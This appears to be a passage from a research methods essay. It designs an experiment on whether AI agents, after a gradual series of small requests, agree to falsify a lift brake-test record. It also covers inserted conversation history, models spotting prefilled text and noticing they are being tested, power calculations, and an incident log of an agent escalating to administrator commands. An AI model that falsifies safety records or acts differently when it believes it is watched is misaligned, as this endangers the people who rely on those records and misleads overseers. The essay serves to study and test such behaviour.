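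As with people, a sound test gives every agent the same final request and varies only what comes before it. Suppose an agent keeps the maintenance records for a company's lifts in a closed simulation. In the final request, a manager asks the agent to record that a lift passed a brake test that never took place. In the gradual condition, nine smaller requests come first, starting with one to record a check as on time when it was a day late. Five groups, or arms, would separate the main influences.

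| Arm | Record before the final request | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Abrupt | The instructions for the job | The rate without any build-up |
| Flat | Nine equally minor requests, which the agent answers itself | The effect of a longer conversation and of practice |
| Gradual | Nine requests, each slightly worse, which the agent answers itself | The effect of rising steps |
| Inserted, as own | The gradual requests, with compliant answers from another run of the same model | The effect of a history without refusals |
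| Inserted, as a colleague's | The same record, credited to another agent | The effect of example alone |

The main comparisons are gradual versus abrupt and gradual versus flat, as in the design for Milgram's procedure. The last two arms separate the effect of an agent's own history from the influence of its peers. If agents that inherit a colleague's falsified entries falsify the brake test as often as agents that falsified the earlier entries themselves, consistency with their own past isn't needed to explain the behavior.

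Every agent should receive the final request, even if it refused earlier ones. Otherwise, the agents most likely to refuse would drop out of the gradual arm.

Researchers can randomly assign an AI agent a history of nine small offences by inserting the record into its input, whereas random assignment of such a history is difficult with people. Only a model's input changes during a task, so a word-for-word copy of a record the model produced should have exactly the same effect as the original. If an agent's own history and an inserted one have different effects, the cause must be what the two records contain, or details that make the inserted one look as if the agent didn't write it.

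Models sometimes notice that text attributed to them is not their own. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) inserted misconduct into the record of Claude Opus 4.5 and later asked whether it had written those passages. It disowned 88% of them, but the test included no misconduct that the model had actually written, so it might have disowned its own misconduct too. In a better-controlled test with harmless preferences, such as indie games over blockbusters, it detected between 9% and 35% of the inserted answers that contradicted its real preference and never disowned an answer of its own.

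Models rarely raised the subject unless asked, but they could still drift back towards their usual answer. Unfamiliar style made insertions easier to detect, and in one case hidden formatting tags revealed them, so the inserted answers should come from another run of the same model, in the same format. The researcher should also ask separate copies of the model who wrote each record, and include genuine records among the inserted ones.

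Researchers should use pilot runs to choose a final request that roughly 30% of agents in the abrupt arm agree to. A much higher rate would leave the steps little room to raise compliance, as in the Polish experiments. The experiment would be just as uninformative if the request were so extreme that no agent in any arm agreed.

### How many runs the test needs

About 356 independent runs in each arm would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 40% at the usual 5% significance threshold. From the same starting rate, the 84 agents in most of Vaid's conditions are enough to reliably detect a rise of about 21 percentage points or more, and the 30 trials for each model and condition in the Milgram variation are enough only for a rise of about 35 points or more.

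Runs of the same scenario are not independent evidence about agents in general, however. The steps might matter a great deal in a story about lifts and not at all in one about expense claims. If every scenario appears in every arm, the uncertainty in the average difference between two arms is approximately:

standard error = √{[v² + (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) ÷ m] ÷ S}

Here S is the number of scenarios, m is the number of runs of each scenario in each arm, p₁ and p₂ are the compliance rates, and v is the standard deviation of the true effect across scenarios. The table assumes compliance rates of 30% and 40%, a v of 20 percentage points, and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It uses a stricter significance threshold of 2.5% because there are two main comparisons.

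| Runs of each scenario in each arm | Scenarios needed | Total runs in each arm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 466 | 466 |
| 6 | 110 | 660 |
| 20 | 60 | 1,200 |
| 100 | 43 | 4,300 |

Beyond a certain point, repeating a scenario adds almost nothing, and even with unlimited runs the researcher would need 39 scenarios. A reasonable plan is to run 120 scenarios six times each in every arm, which takes 720 runs per arm and 3,600 per model. Testing four models would take 14,400 runs, fewer than Vaid's total. The scenarios have to differ in substance, since ten versions of the lift story with new names would provide little more evidence than one.

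The scenarios also need to be unfamiliar to the model. A researcher can describe each one to separate copies of the model and ask whether it resembles a known experiment and what result they would expect. The researcher should drop any scenario that reminds them of Milgram. Real incidents are a good source of less familiar material. In the logs that Cuadros and Maiga published, their agent moves from an ordinary installation to a forced one, then to a system-wide one, an attempt to set up authentication and finally an administrator command. In a scenario based on this sequence, technical obstacles would prompt each step, instead of a manager.

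To deal with evaluation awareness, the researcher could follow Holland and vary what agents believe before they act. In every arm, the instructions would say that the company and its lifts are fictional in half the runs, and give ordinary details of a working business in the other half. The main comparisons would need no extra runs, because the split is the same in every arm. If the steps have a similar effect in both versions, disbelief is a less likely explanation for that effect, although detecting a small difference would take a larger experiment.

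The main analysis should include runs in which the model mentions being tested, and the researcher should report separately how often this happens. A series of increasingly suspicious requests may itself prompt such remarks, so discarding these runs would remove more from the gradual arm than from the abrupt one.

All of these decisions belong in a public preregistration, along with the exact model versions, the two main comparisons and the rule for handling badly formatted answers. The simplest measure is whether the false brake test is in the maintenance file at the end of the run. It does not depend on another model's judgement, and a refusal in the wrong format still counts as a refusal.

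Researchers should test current models from several developers, because a test of gpt-5.6-luna alone would have missed the behaviour of Claude Opus 5.5. They should analyse each model separately before averaging, since a large effect in one model and none in three others would otherwise look like a small effect in all four. When a developer replaces a model, researchers can rerun the same preregistered test on the new one, adding some new scenarios in case the old ones have entered its training data.
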